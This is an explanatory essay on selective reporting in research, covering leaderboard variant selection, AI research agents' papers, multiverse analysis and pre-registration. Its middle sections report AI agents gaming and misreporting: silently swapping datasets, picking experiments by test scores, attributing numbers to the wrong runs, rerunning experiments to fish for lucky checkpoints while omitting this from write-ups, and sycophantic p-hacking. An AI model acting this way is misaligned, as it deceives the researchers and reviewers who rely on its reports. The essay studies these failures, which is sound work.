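Moving up one place on the leaderboard is hardly ever evidence of a better model. Neighbours in a sorted list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores, and for most neighbouring pairs, ordinary sampling error is enough to explain the lead, even without hidden variants. The leaderboard as a whole still has meaning, because models far apart may differ clearly.

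Unreported variants matter for the few larger leads. The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would remain statistically significant after correcting for 13 to 17 variants, at the correlations between variants that Yang and Chen took from public model families. For it to remain significant with 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for selection in the other estimates. On the second version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after all the corrections Yang and Chen applied for 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56.

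Yang and Chen take the figure of 27 variants from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and they have no evidence that anyone tested that many for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their method also applies only if a company fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores, rather than using each score to design the next variant.

### Evidence from reused test sets

Studies in 2019 found that this kind of repeated tuning to one test set, which had worried researchers for years, did less harm than many expected. Recht and co-authors collected new test images for two famous image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. Roelofs and co-authors examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one set of data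 before a separate set decided the winners. They found little evidence of entrants overfitting, or tuning their models so closely to the first set that the models did much worse on the second.

Part of the reason may be the similarity that Yang and Chen describe. Mania and co-authors showed in 2019 that ImageNet models share more mistakes than expected from their accuracy, and that this makes a test set safer to reuse.

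These findings are good evidence that years of published progress did not come from luck on old test sets. They are less informative about private selection on a leaderboard, partly because the gaps between models there are smaller. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, and picking the best of 27 independent attempts adds about 0.6 points. That is trivial compared with a decade of progress, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard.

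The other reason is that companies can make unequal numbers of attempts on a leaderboard. If every company tests about the same number of variants, all the scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking changes little. If one company tests 27 and another tests one, only the first company's score rises. Kaggle also based its final ranking on new data, whereas a newly released model's first score on Arena may come from the votes that its maker used to choose it.

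Later results for language models are mixed. In 2024 Zhang and co-authors wrote new school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the strongest models showed little sign of overfitting. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some training methods raised scores on the 2024 AIME questions but not on the 2025 ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of private selection, because a model may also have seen the older questions during training. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the scores of the variants that companies tested but never released.

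## Selective and misattributed results in papers written by AI agents

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs and edit files. Given a research question, it plans experiments, writes and runs the code, uses the results to decide what to try next, and writes a paper. It can quickly try many versions of an experiment and report only one, much as a company can test many private variants for a leaderboard. But an agent usually leaves a log of what it ran, so anyone with the log can check the paper against it.

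### Four failures on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the language models in these systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The researchers then tested separately for each of four failures.

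The researchers first tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. They gave each system a list of 20 datasets, under random names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. Each dataset came with a previous best score, which the researchers had set higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the scores and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of 945 runs. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the previous scores. This looks like cherry-picking, but a high previous score is also harder to beat, so the choice did not clearly help the system's own method.

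To detect peeking at test data, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items. A method that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that the test answers have leaked into training. In 40 runs, four scores were far above these levels, including three of 100%, all from The AI Scientist v2. The researchers found that the system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and they found no peeking. Such replacements occurred in seven of the 40 runs, and the finished papers did not always mention them. Comparing those 100% scores with other people's scores is about as misleading as if the system had peeked.

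Luo and colleagues tested whether AI agents choose flattering metrics by inventing two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many different colours. The researchers could lower either measure by choosing which labels to flip. A system that favoured high scores would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower. The AI Scientist v2 mostly reported both measures or replaced both with something else. The researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse, though with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a strong tendency.

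### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Both systems did fail the fourth test. Each has a step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop further or report, and this step had access to the test scores. It should use only training scores and scores on validation data, which is reserved for choosing between versions. Otherwise the test set no longer gives an independent measure of the chosen experiment.

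Luo and colleagues picked five experiments from each of 20 projects so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices before and after the reversal.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
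|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 choices, but these are ten repeats of the same 20 projects, which provide less information than 200 separate projects would. The change in The AI Scientist v2 is still far too large to be due to chance.

The experiment does not measure how much this selection inflates published scores. The inflation depends on the size of the test set. If five methods are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best of the five will score about half a point too high on 10,000 test items and almost 5 points too high on 100. Developers could prevent the problem by hiding the test scores until the system has made its final choice.

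### What the logs add

Reviewers have already accepted papers produced largely by AI systems, including one at the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could find the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which projects had the failure. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

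For selection by test score, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. This is expected, because a paper that reports one experiment does not show the four that the system rejected. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

That is a good idea, but an automatic audit of this quality could not be used to reject papers. Even with the logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular failure, fewer than a quarter of the papers the audit flagged would have that failure. The researchers also had to plant some of the failures by hand, including all the leaks of test data, and planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. A careful human reviewer might do better, with or without the logs.

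### Numbers from the wrong experiment

In 2026 Kim and co-authors released *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each paper together with the agent's files, checking the paper's integrity before its scientific merit. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four, while the other six agents wrote none.

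The judge applied about 18 criteria to each submission, and failing one was enough to fail the whole check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the verdicts and found that the most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the verdicts on that question.

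Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they set aside 45 that were not results, 211 remained.

| Where the number came from | Count |
|---|---|
| The experiment, metric and run that the paper described | 158 |
| A different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source in the agent's files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic check had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong place. Their figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all numerical results were unsupported.

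In one paper, the agent reported the baseline's score as the new method's. In others, it reported a standard deviation as an average, or one seed's result as the average over several seeds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard most of this as poor record-keeping, which developers could reduce by having agents insert numbers directly from result files. Careless mistakes should make a method look worse about as often as better, so counting how many of the 47 errors favoured the agent's own method would help test that explanation.

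### Why finding the number somewhere is not enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Checking a paper's numbers by looking for matches in the files fails because the files contain so many numbers. Suppose they hold 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the paper reports a value to three decimal places. There are about 1,000 possible values, so the chance that a given value appears by coincidence is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000, or about 86%. When the researchers changed the last digits of real claims to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

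This also weakens the study's main conclusion, because the 81% alone cannot show that agents confuse numbers more often than they invent them. Even if the agents had invented every unsupported number, most of those numbers would still have turned up somewhere in the files. For example, a paper on quantum computing reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds. The baseline's score under the new method's name looks much more like a mix-up.

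The researchers built a stricter check:

1. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. Compare the words around the number with the label of each entry, and score how well they match.
3. Repeat this for up to ten slightly different numbers, which are wrong by construction.
4. Approve the original number only if its score is high enough and beats all the wrong ones.

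Of the 85 numbers this check approved, 78 (92%) had the right source. But it approved only about 23% of all results, and most of the numbers it did not approve were also correct, so failing the check is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human readers, accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 from the wrong source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the strict check on 99 submissions. On average, 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers passed, as did 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% passed for each of the other seven agents. The researchers argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, since the check finds about the same share of correct numbers for every agent. But that share is only about a third, and at that rate 76% of Astra's numbers could not have passed even if all were correct, so the share must be higher for Astra.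 Some of the gap probably comes from how clearly each agent labels its files.

### How much the verdict depends on the judge

The figure of 21 passes out of 135 depends on the judge as well as the agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions using the same criteria. Opus passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed about eight submissions, and Opus was more lenient on seven of those.

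Each judge gave fairly consistent results, so repeating its assessment would not have revealed the problem. With both judges, OpenAI's agents had the fewest failures and the open-weight agents had the most, so OpenAI's lead is not simply a result of using an OpenAI model as the judge.

Opus failed Anthropic's agents on 8.6 percentage points fewer criteria than Astra did, and OpenAI's agents on 2.2 points fewer. The difference between developers was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that Opus favoured models from its own developer. Astra had also failed OpenAI's agents on only 3.5% of the criteria, so their rate could not have fallen by 8.6 points. The two judges ran in different software, which may explain some of their disagreement. No experts settled the disputed verdicts, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

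### Rerunning the same experiment until the score improves

An agent can also mislead with a real number from the right experiment, if it ran that experiment many times and reported only the best result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe two agents that did this in InnovationEval, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method for language models that would beat a strong baseline. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

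When Fable 5 and Sol made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and some scored higher by chance. Their transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up left them out.

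Without the gains from the reruns, Fable 5's method gave no improvement. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times, Sol's gave 15% of the human researchers' improvement. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up did not mention the source.

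The inflation from reruns can be large because agents' results vary widely between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this variation for coding agents improving a piece of starting code. Telling apart two agents that used the same language model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The highest scores also came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, so keeping only the top run tends to select for rule-breaking as well as luck.

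The transcripts from InnovationEval are better evidence of what happened than a human researcher's paper usually provides, but they do not establish intent. Owen and Bye say that the reruns could reflect deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Whatever the cause, the write-ups left out information that readers needed. The findings come from one task and a few agents, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

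The person instructing an agent may contribute to its selective reporting. In a Stanford technical report from February 2026, cited in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and co-authors study p-hacking by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They link it to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents in InnovationEval were told to beat a baseline, and they might have done fewer reruns if they had been told to find out whether a method works.

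### Running the alternatives on purpose

Agents can also run many analyses for an honest reason, to find out how much a published result depends on a choice its authors made. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible analysis of the same data and reports all the results. This used to take a great deal of labour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which 164 teams spent about 27 years of combined work analysing the same financial data.

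Gao and Xiao first repeated that kind of study with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. The agents disagreed, mostly because they made different but reasonable choices. The middle half of their estimates of how fast trading volume had grown spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of that spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the spread was at most a quarter of a percentage point.

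Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the disagreement. Most of it disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

For their main study, Gao and Xiao gave different agents different jobs:

1. One agent lists the choices in a published paper that could reasonably have gone another way.
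2. A separate agent removes the invalid options and decides how to calculate statistical significance, before anybody has seen a result.
3. A third agent runs all the remaining combinations.
4. A fourth agent reviews the third one's work, and nobody reads the results until the work has passed.

They applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, which produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper took hours of computing and cost tens of dollars. The agents reproduced the original estimates for every paper, but some conclusions held up much better than others. The table shows five of the ten papers. Paper D made two claims, and its figures are for the first.

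| Paper | Valid analyses with the same direction of effect | Valid analyses with the same direction and a significant result | Choice that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99% | 78% | Which part of the data to analyse |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether to check for an effect before one was possible |
| A | 100% | 30% | Which other factors to adjust for |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to group the data when calculating standard errors |
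| E | 22% | 0% | Whether to use groups already affected by a change as a comparison |

In seven of the ten papers, the main result stayed significant in 30% or fewer of the valid analyses. Paper C shows how this can happen even when the direction of an effect rarely changes. If a company changes its rules in 20 cities and a researcher studies 100,000 customers, the researcher should cluster the standard error by city, as Miller recommends for test questions about the same passage. Clustering makes the standard error larger, so a significant result may no longer be significant.

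The published papers rarely discussed the choices that mattered most. Five described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

The percentages depend on which alternatives the first agent listed and which ones the second accepted, so they are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. In the pilot study, agents considered a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so the list may leave out good alternatives. A real effect can also lose significance because an alternative method has less statistical power. The most useful part of the output is the name of the choice that changes the answer, because other researchers can then debate that choice.

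A researcher could also use the same tool to p-hack for tens of dollars by running more than a hundred defensible analyses, publishing the one with the lowest p-value and deleting the rest.

For the same reason, a multiverse analysis can't reveal why authors chose the analysis they published. One author may have run a single analysis in good faith, using methods that were standard at the time, while another tried 50 and kept the best. If they published the same paper, the agents would produce the same table for both. A reader would need a log of the analyses each author ran, or a plan recorded beforehand, to tell the two apart. Gao and Xiao left out the names of the ten papers to protect their authors' reputations.

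## Pre-registration and registered reports

A plan filed before the data existed can help an author show that they ran only one analysis. Pre-registration requires only a public registry, while a registered report also requires a journal that will accept the study before anyone knows the results.

### How the two procedures work

To pre-register a study, researchers take four steps:

1. They write down their hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, statistical test and rules for excluding data.
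2. They file this plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records the date and preserves that version.
3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
4. They report every planned result, explain any departures from the plan and label all other analyses as exploratory.

Nobody has to review the plan, and a journal can still reject the finished paper because the results are dull. In a registered report, reviewers get involved before the study begins:

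1. At stage 1, the authors send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it. They can ask for changes.
3. If they are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors run the study.
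5. At stage 2, reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the results support the conclusions.

| Problem | Pre-registration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| HARKing, p-hacking or switching the main outcome | Visible to anyone who compares the paper with the plan | Reviewers make that comparison |
| Too few participants, or a weak baseline | Little effect | Reviewers can object before the study starts |
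| Publication bias | Leaves a trace of unpublished studies | Largely removed for accepted plans |
| Errors in the analysis | Little effect | Reviewers may catch some in advance |
| Invented data | No effect | No effect |

Authors can still abandon a registered report after a disappointing result, but they give up a guaranteed publication by doing so.

### Evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

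The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the 96% is hard to explain without selection, because even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average power of about 0.96. But authors chose their format rather than being randomly assigned one. Those who choose registered reports may already be more careful. They may also save the format for risky ideas, since the journal will publish a negative result. We therefore can't infer from the 44% how often the ordinary papers would have found support if they had been registered reports.

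Pre-registration without in-principle acceptance looks much less effective. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants instead of 116, and 55% of them included a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others.

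One likely reason is that the sample contained only published papers, all of which had earned a badge or a prize for pre-registration. It therefore could not include studies that researchers abandoned after a negative result. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted results that matched a planned hypothesis in the pre-registered studies, but nearly every result in the others, including minor ones, which are probably positive less often. This difference could hide a real benefit of pre-registration.

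The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* is testing a related idea in a randomised trial. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, journals randomly assign the paper either to the usual revision process or to one where authors submit a plan for the extra work and can get in-principle acceptance before they do it. By the end of May 2025, seven journals had randomised 24 papers, only five of which had a final decision. Even a clear result would apply only to plans for revisions, and a plan for a whole study may work differently.

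### The conference tracks in software engineering

The first registered-report track at a software engineering conference opened in 2020 at MSR, which covers mining software repositories. Tracks followed at ICSME, which covers software maintenance, and at ESEM. *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) describes how the tracks work. Conference reviewers assess a stage 1 plan of about six pages, and the researchers present it at the conference. After the study, they send the full paper to the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, which has agreed to honour the conference's in-principle acceptance.

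The table shows what had become of the plans by late 2022.

| Year of the conference | Plans with in-principle acceptance | Full papers submitted | Full papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the plans from 2020 had led to a published paper after about two years, a respectable share for studies run during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ernst and Baldassarre warn that their records may be incomplete. They do not say how many of the six published papers had positive results, and six would be too few for a useful comparison with ordinary experiments, in which Jørgensen and co-authors found that 51% of tests were significant.

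At MSR in 2020, 25 authors and reviewers answered a survey about the new registered reports track, and all of them said they would submit to such a track again. Eighteen were comfortable that an accepted plan could lead to a paper in a leading journal, and six were uncomfortable with this. One reviewer disliked being responsible for that decision so early in the process.

The registered-report tracks have had more trouble with exploratory studies. A typical one tries several learning algorithms on bug reports with no prior hypothesis about which will perform best. From 2021, MSR gave some of these plans "continuity acceptance", which lets the study proceed but does not promise publication. Reviewers then assess the finished paper in depth. ICSME and ESEM later adopted the same policy.

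The organisers explain why they withhold the promise in a passage of the MSR and ESEM call that a later paper quotes, writing of a new method that "we do not know whether it is any better than a traditional approach". But if publication depends on the new method doing better, publication bias returns. A better reason to withhold the promise is that the authors have not settled their analysis. Once they have fixed the data, the baselines and the measure of success, reviewers can judge the comparison without knowing which method will do better, even if the authors have no hypothesis.

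The format is still in use, though its future is somewhat uncertain. ICSME 2026's *Call for Registrations* continued the track but noted that the organisers were still finalising their agreement with the journal.

### A form for experiments with programmers

Many plans leave out details that a reader would need to check them. In *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments*, Bett, Baldassare and colleagues (2026) looked for a standard form that would help. They compared the 11 forms on the OSF with 37 guidelines for reporting software engineering experiments.

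None of the pre-registration forms covered all 37 items. The OSF's form for qualitative research, such as interview studies, came closest with 33, followed by its general pre-registration form with 31. Bett and colleagues recommend combining the two forms, which the OSF does not currently allow.

The general form is the better choice for an experiment, despite its lower score. Bett and colleagues found that it has fields for randomisation, sample size and missing data, all of which the qualitative form lacks. The qualitative form scored higher because they credited it with covering items such as keywords, conclusions and lessons learned, but researchers can't write conclusions or lessons learned before running the experiment. The guidelines describe a finished report, so a checklist for plans should drop such items and give more weight to decisions that researchers could change after seeing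 the data.

Bett and colleagues present their work as a first step towards a template. They intend to have students and instructors write plans with and without the template and to compare the quality of those plans.

### Letting anyone test a proposal

Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose replacing the standard ICSE research paper, in which the same people invent a method and test it, with two kinds of paper.

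1. Researchers submit a "registered proposal" with a new idea, the reasons it might work, a detailed plan for testing it and criteria for suitable test material.
2. Reviewers judge the proposal without results, and the authors present it at the conference.
3. The following year, anyone may test the idea and submit a "results report", with the data and code. The inventors can do so too, under the same standards.
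4. Reviewers check that the testers followed the plan. The chair dismisses any reviewer who tries to change it at this point.

Conferences already have tracks for replications and negative results, but Massacci and Mbaka complain that these papers have lower status. Under their scheme, both new kinds of paper would belong to the main programme.

Inventors would get a publication for a good idea and a sound plan, so they would have less need to show that the idea works. A rival team would have no reason to favor the method, and if three teams tested it, readers could see how much the results varied. Massacci and Mbaka expect most ideas to fail when somebody else tests them.

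It is less clear who would do the testing. Building and running another group's tool can take months, and the reward would be a shorter paper about someone else's idea. Even among authors who had planned their own study and been promised publication, only 16 of 31 had submitted results by late 2022. Famous proposals might attract several teams while most attract none. The conference would then have published many ideas with no evidence that they work.

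Two details would also bring back the pressure for positive results. Massacci and Mbaka want to give awards to proposals whose results hold up, and they consider in-principle acceptance unnecessary for results reports. A tester who expects a positive result to be better received has a reason to look for one, and the proposal's criteria for choosing projects may be broad enough to allow it. If 50 software projects qualify, the tester can try ten and report the best. Requiring testers to name their projects before running anything, and accepting reports based on that list, would fix most of this.

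Massacci and Mbaka support the proposal with comments from a survey of software engineering researchers. They selected comments containing words such as "novelty" and "replication", so the quotations are good evidence that some respondents are unhappy with the present system. The quotations do not show that these respondents would want the proposed replacement.

### Benchmarks that anyone can run first

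Machine-learning researchers have tried the format too. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers assessed proposals submitted without results, and the organisers published a volume of papers from each workshop. The workshops did not lead to a permanent track, and reviewers for the main conference still see the results before they decide.

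One obstacle to pre-registration in machine learning is that most benchmarks are public. In an experiment with programmers, the data do not exist until people take part. But a machine-learning researcher can run a new method on MATH-500, see that it wins, and then file a plan predicting that result. The time stamp shows when the researcher filed the plan, but not whether anyone had already run the test. Studies of old GitHub records have the same problem.

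The researcher therefore needs to pre-register a test on data that does not exist yet or that somebody else is keeping secret, such as next year's AIME questions, a hidden test set or the next six months of commits. New random seeds help a little because they stop a team from reporting a lucky training run, but the team can still choose a benchmark on which its method already does well.

### Committing to the next language model

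Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, for example to decide whether a review is positive or a news story is biased. They then run statistical tests on the labels. Since the wording of the prompt can change the labels, a researcher can try prompts until the test gives the desired result. Baumann and co-authors called this "large language model hacking" in 2025.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a diet programme works, and uses a language model to classify on which of two days in a food diary each participant ate less. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher then adds to the prompt that the second day came after a promising programme, changes the model's temperature, and puts ten participants in each prompt, until one version gives a significant result. Anyone who reruns that version with the same model will probably get the same answer, so the finding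 looks reproducible.

One safeguard is to have people label part of the data and use their labels to correct the model's errors. According to Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, this leaves researchers free to try many prompts, and Baumann and co-authors found that such corrections also miss more real effects. Thomas and colleagues propose a different solution:

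1. Develop the prompt and the analysis on existing models.
2. File a plan with the exact prompt, settings and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for a company to release the first eligible model.
4. Run the analysis on that model and report the result.

A researcher can't tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. This helps less if a prompt that misleads one model also misleads the next.

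Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, models decided whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any answer above 0% AI was wrong. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries, and the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as producing a false result if it put the share of AI reviews at 3% or more, or of lower-calorie second days at 53% or more.

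Small changes in the prompt or model could greatly change the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given ten at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the next model released, labelled none as AI-written with the same ten-at-a-time prompt.

| Task | False results on one model | Did not carry over to the next model |
|---|---|---|
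| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Most of these models already existed when Thomas and colleagues filed their own plan on March 25, 2026. Six came out later, and the first of them, Grok 4.20, was the prospective test. Seven combinations had produced false results on the model released just before the plan, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for this proportion runs from about 49% to 97%, and it should be wider because all seven involve the same two models.

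The 53% threshold in the food-diary task is lenient. A hundred coin flips will produce at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and a significant result would require 59%. In the published figures, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and prompt reached 53%. Prompts that had already worked on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, which is barely above the overall rate, so the protocol removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a good prompt. It removed less of that advantage in the peer-review task, where 26% of the false results carried over to the next model but only 12% of all combinations produced one.

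Thomas and colleagues also checked that the protocol would not hide real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in calories more often. The next model detected this difference about as reliably as a second test with the same model did.

A researcher could try to cheat by filing several plans privately and publishing only the one that worked. If five plans each have an independent 27% chance of success, at least one will succeed 79% of the time. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another eventually makes every plan public. Making the plans public helps only if reviewers search for them.

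The protocol also can't protect against a prompt that misleads nearly every model in the same way. Researchers still need some human labels to guard against that.

### A plan for comparing two methods

Suppose a team has invented a training method, B, that seems to make a small language model better at school mathematics than the standard method, A, does. In pilot experiments on public benchmarks, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training runs. The team could file the following plan.

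| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Existing data | Pilot scores for A and B on public benchmarks, attached. No scores on the test questions, which outside teachers will write after the filing date. |
| Hypothesis | Models trained with B score higher than models trained with A. |
| Main outcome | Percentage of correct answers on 1,000 new questions. |
| Conditions | Same starting model, training data, prompt, temperature and answer limit. The team has already tried 20 settings for each method on the same validation data. Chosen settings attached. |
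| Sample size | Ten training runs per method, with seeds 101 to 110. |
| Analysis | One two-sided Welch's t-test on the 20 scores, with a threshold of 0.05. Report the difference and its 95% confidence interval. |
| Exclusions | Replace a run only if the program crashes, using the next seed from 111 upwards. Count unreadable answers as wrong. |
| Conclusion | "B is better" only if the test is significant and B has the higher average. Otherwise, "no clear difference". |
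| Other analyses | Scores by topic, labelled as exploratory. |
| Publication | All 20 scores and every saved answer, whatever the result. |

Ten runs per method give about 80% power to detect a 2-point difference, if the standard deviation stays at 1.5. The new questions matter most, because the team can't have tested the models on them before filing. Equal tuning reduces the risk of a weak baseline, and the named seeds prevent the team from training 30 models and reporting the best ten.

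The result would still apply to only one starting model and one set of questions. The team might also have picked A because it knew of a stronger method that B would not beat. Reviewers of a registered report could ask for a comparison with that method before the team spent anything on the 20 runs.

### Cost, speed, exploration and vague plans

Registered reports are more work for everyone. Authors have to settle details they might otherwise leave for later, and Ernst and Baldassarre describe editors tracking papers across several conference and journal systems. If a reviewer leaves between the two stages, the replacement may have to start again. The main counterargument is that early criticism can save far more work than it causes, because reviewers can catch a flawed design before the experiment is run instead of having to reject the paper afterwards.

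Delay is a more serious objection. Bett and colleagues note that reviewing a plan can take several months, which a student with a deadline may not have, and approval from an ethics committee can add more. Authors may get some of that time back at stage 2, but how much is unclear. Ernst and Baldassarre write in one place that the first decision on a full paper is usually minor revisions, and in another that the papers have nearly always needed major revisions.

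Plain pre-registration avoids most of the delay. In psychology, van den Akker and colleagues found no significant difference in review time between pre-registered papers and others (258 days compared with 269). Researchers would have waited a median of about ten days for the next language model in the period Thomas and colleagues studied. In machine learning, where a model may be out of date within months, plain pre-registration is usually more realistic. A registered report makes more sense for a question that will still matter in five years, such as whether test-driven development reduces bugs.

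Researchers can still follow up surprises by adding labelled exploratory analyses, although some fear that a fixed plan will prevent this. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* also gives some evidence that the format does not make research dull. It describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. However, the registered reports came from researchers who had chosen the format. A detailed plan offers little beyond early advice for a study that is exploratory from start to finish, such as open-ended interviews in which each answer shapes the next question.

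A vague plan may be worse than none, because it lends credibility to a result without restricting the analysis. For example, "We will compare the methods on standard benchmarks" would permit almost every form of selective reporting. Stage 1 reviewers can insist on more detail, although some participants in the MSR track complained that four pages did not leave enough room for it. Thomas and colleagues suggest a useful test for the plan's rule on which models to include: an outsider should be able to decide from the rule alone whether any new model is eligible.

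Even the careful plan that Thomas and colleagues filed left open which model to start from. In their prospective test, they started from GPT 5.4, which was released shortly before they filed the plan and was not on its list of models already tested. This produced seven false results. Starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, the latest model on the list, would have produced five, none of which would have carried over to Grok 4.20. The choice therefore made their protocol look slightly worse, and readers can check this because Thomas and colleagues disclosed the late addition and published the results for every model.

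## Publishing negative results and reporting every run

A pre-registered plan shows readers that a study was started, but they still need the result, and researchers often don't publish failed studies. Conferences have created several ways to publish negative results. Not every failure is worth publishing, because many experiments fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested.

### What a failed experiment can rule out

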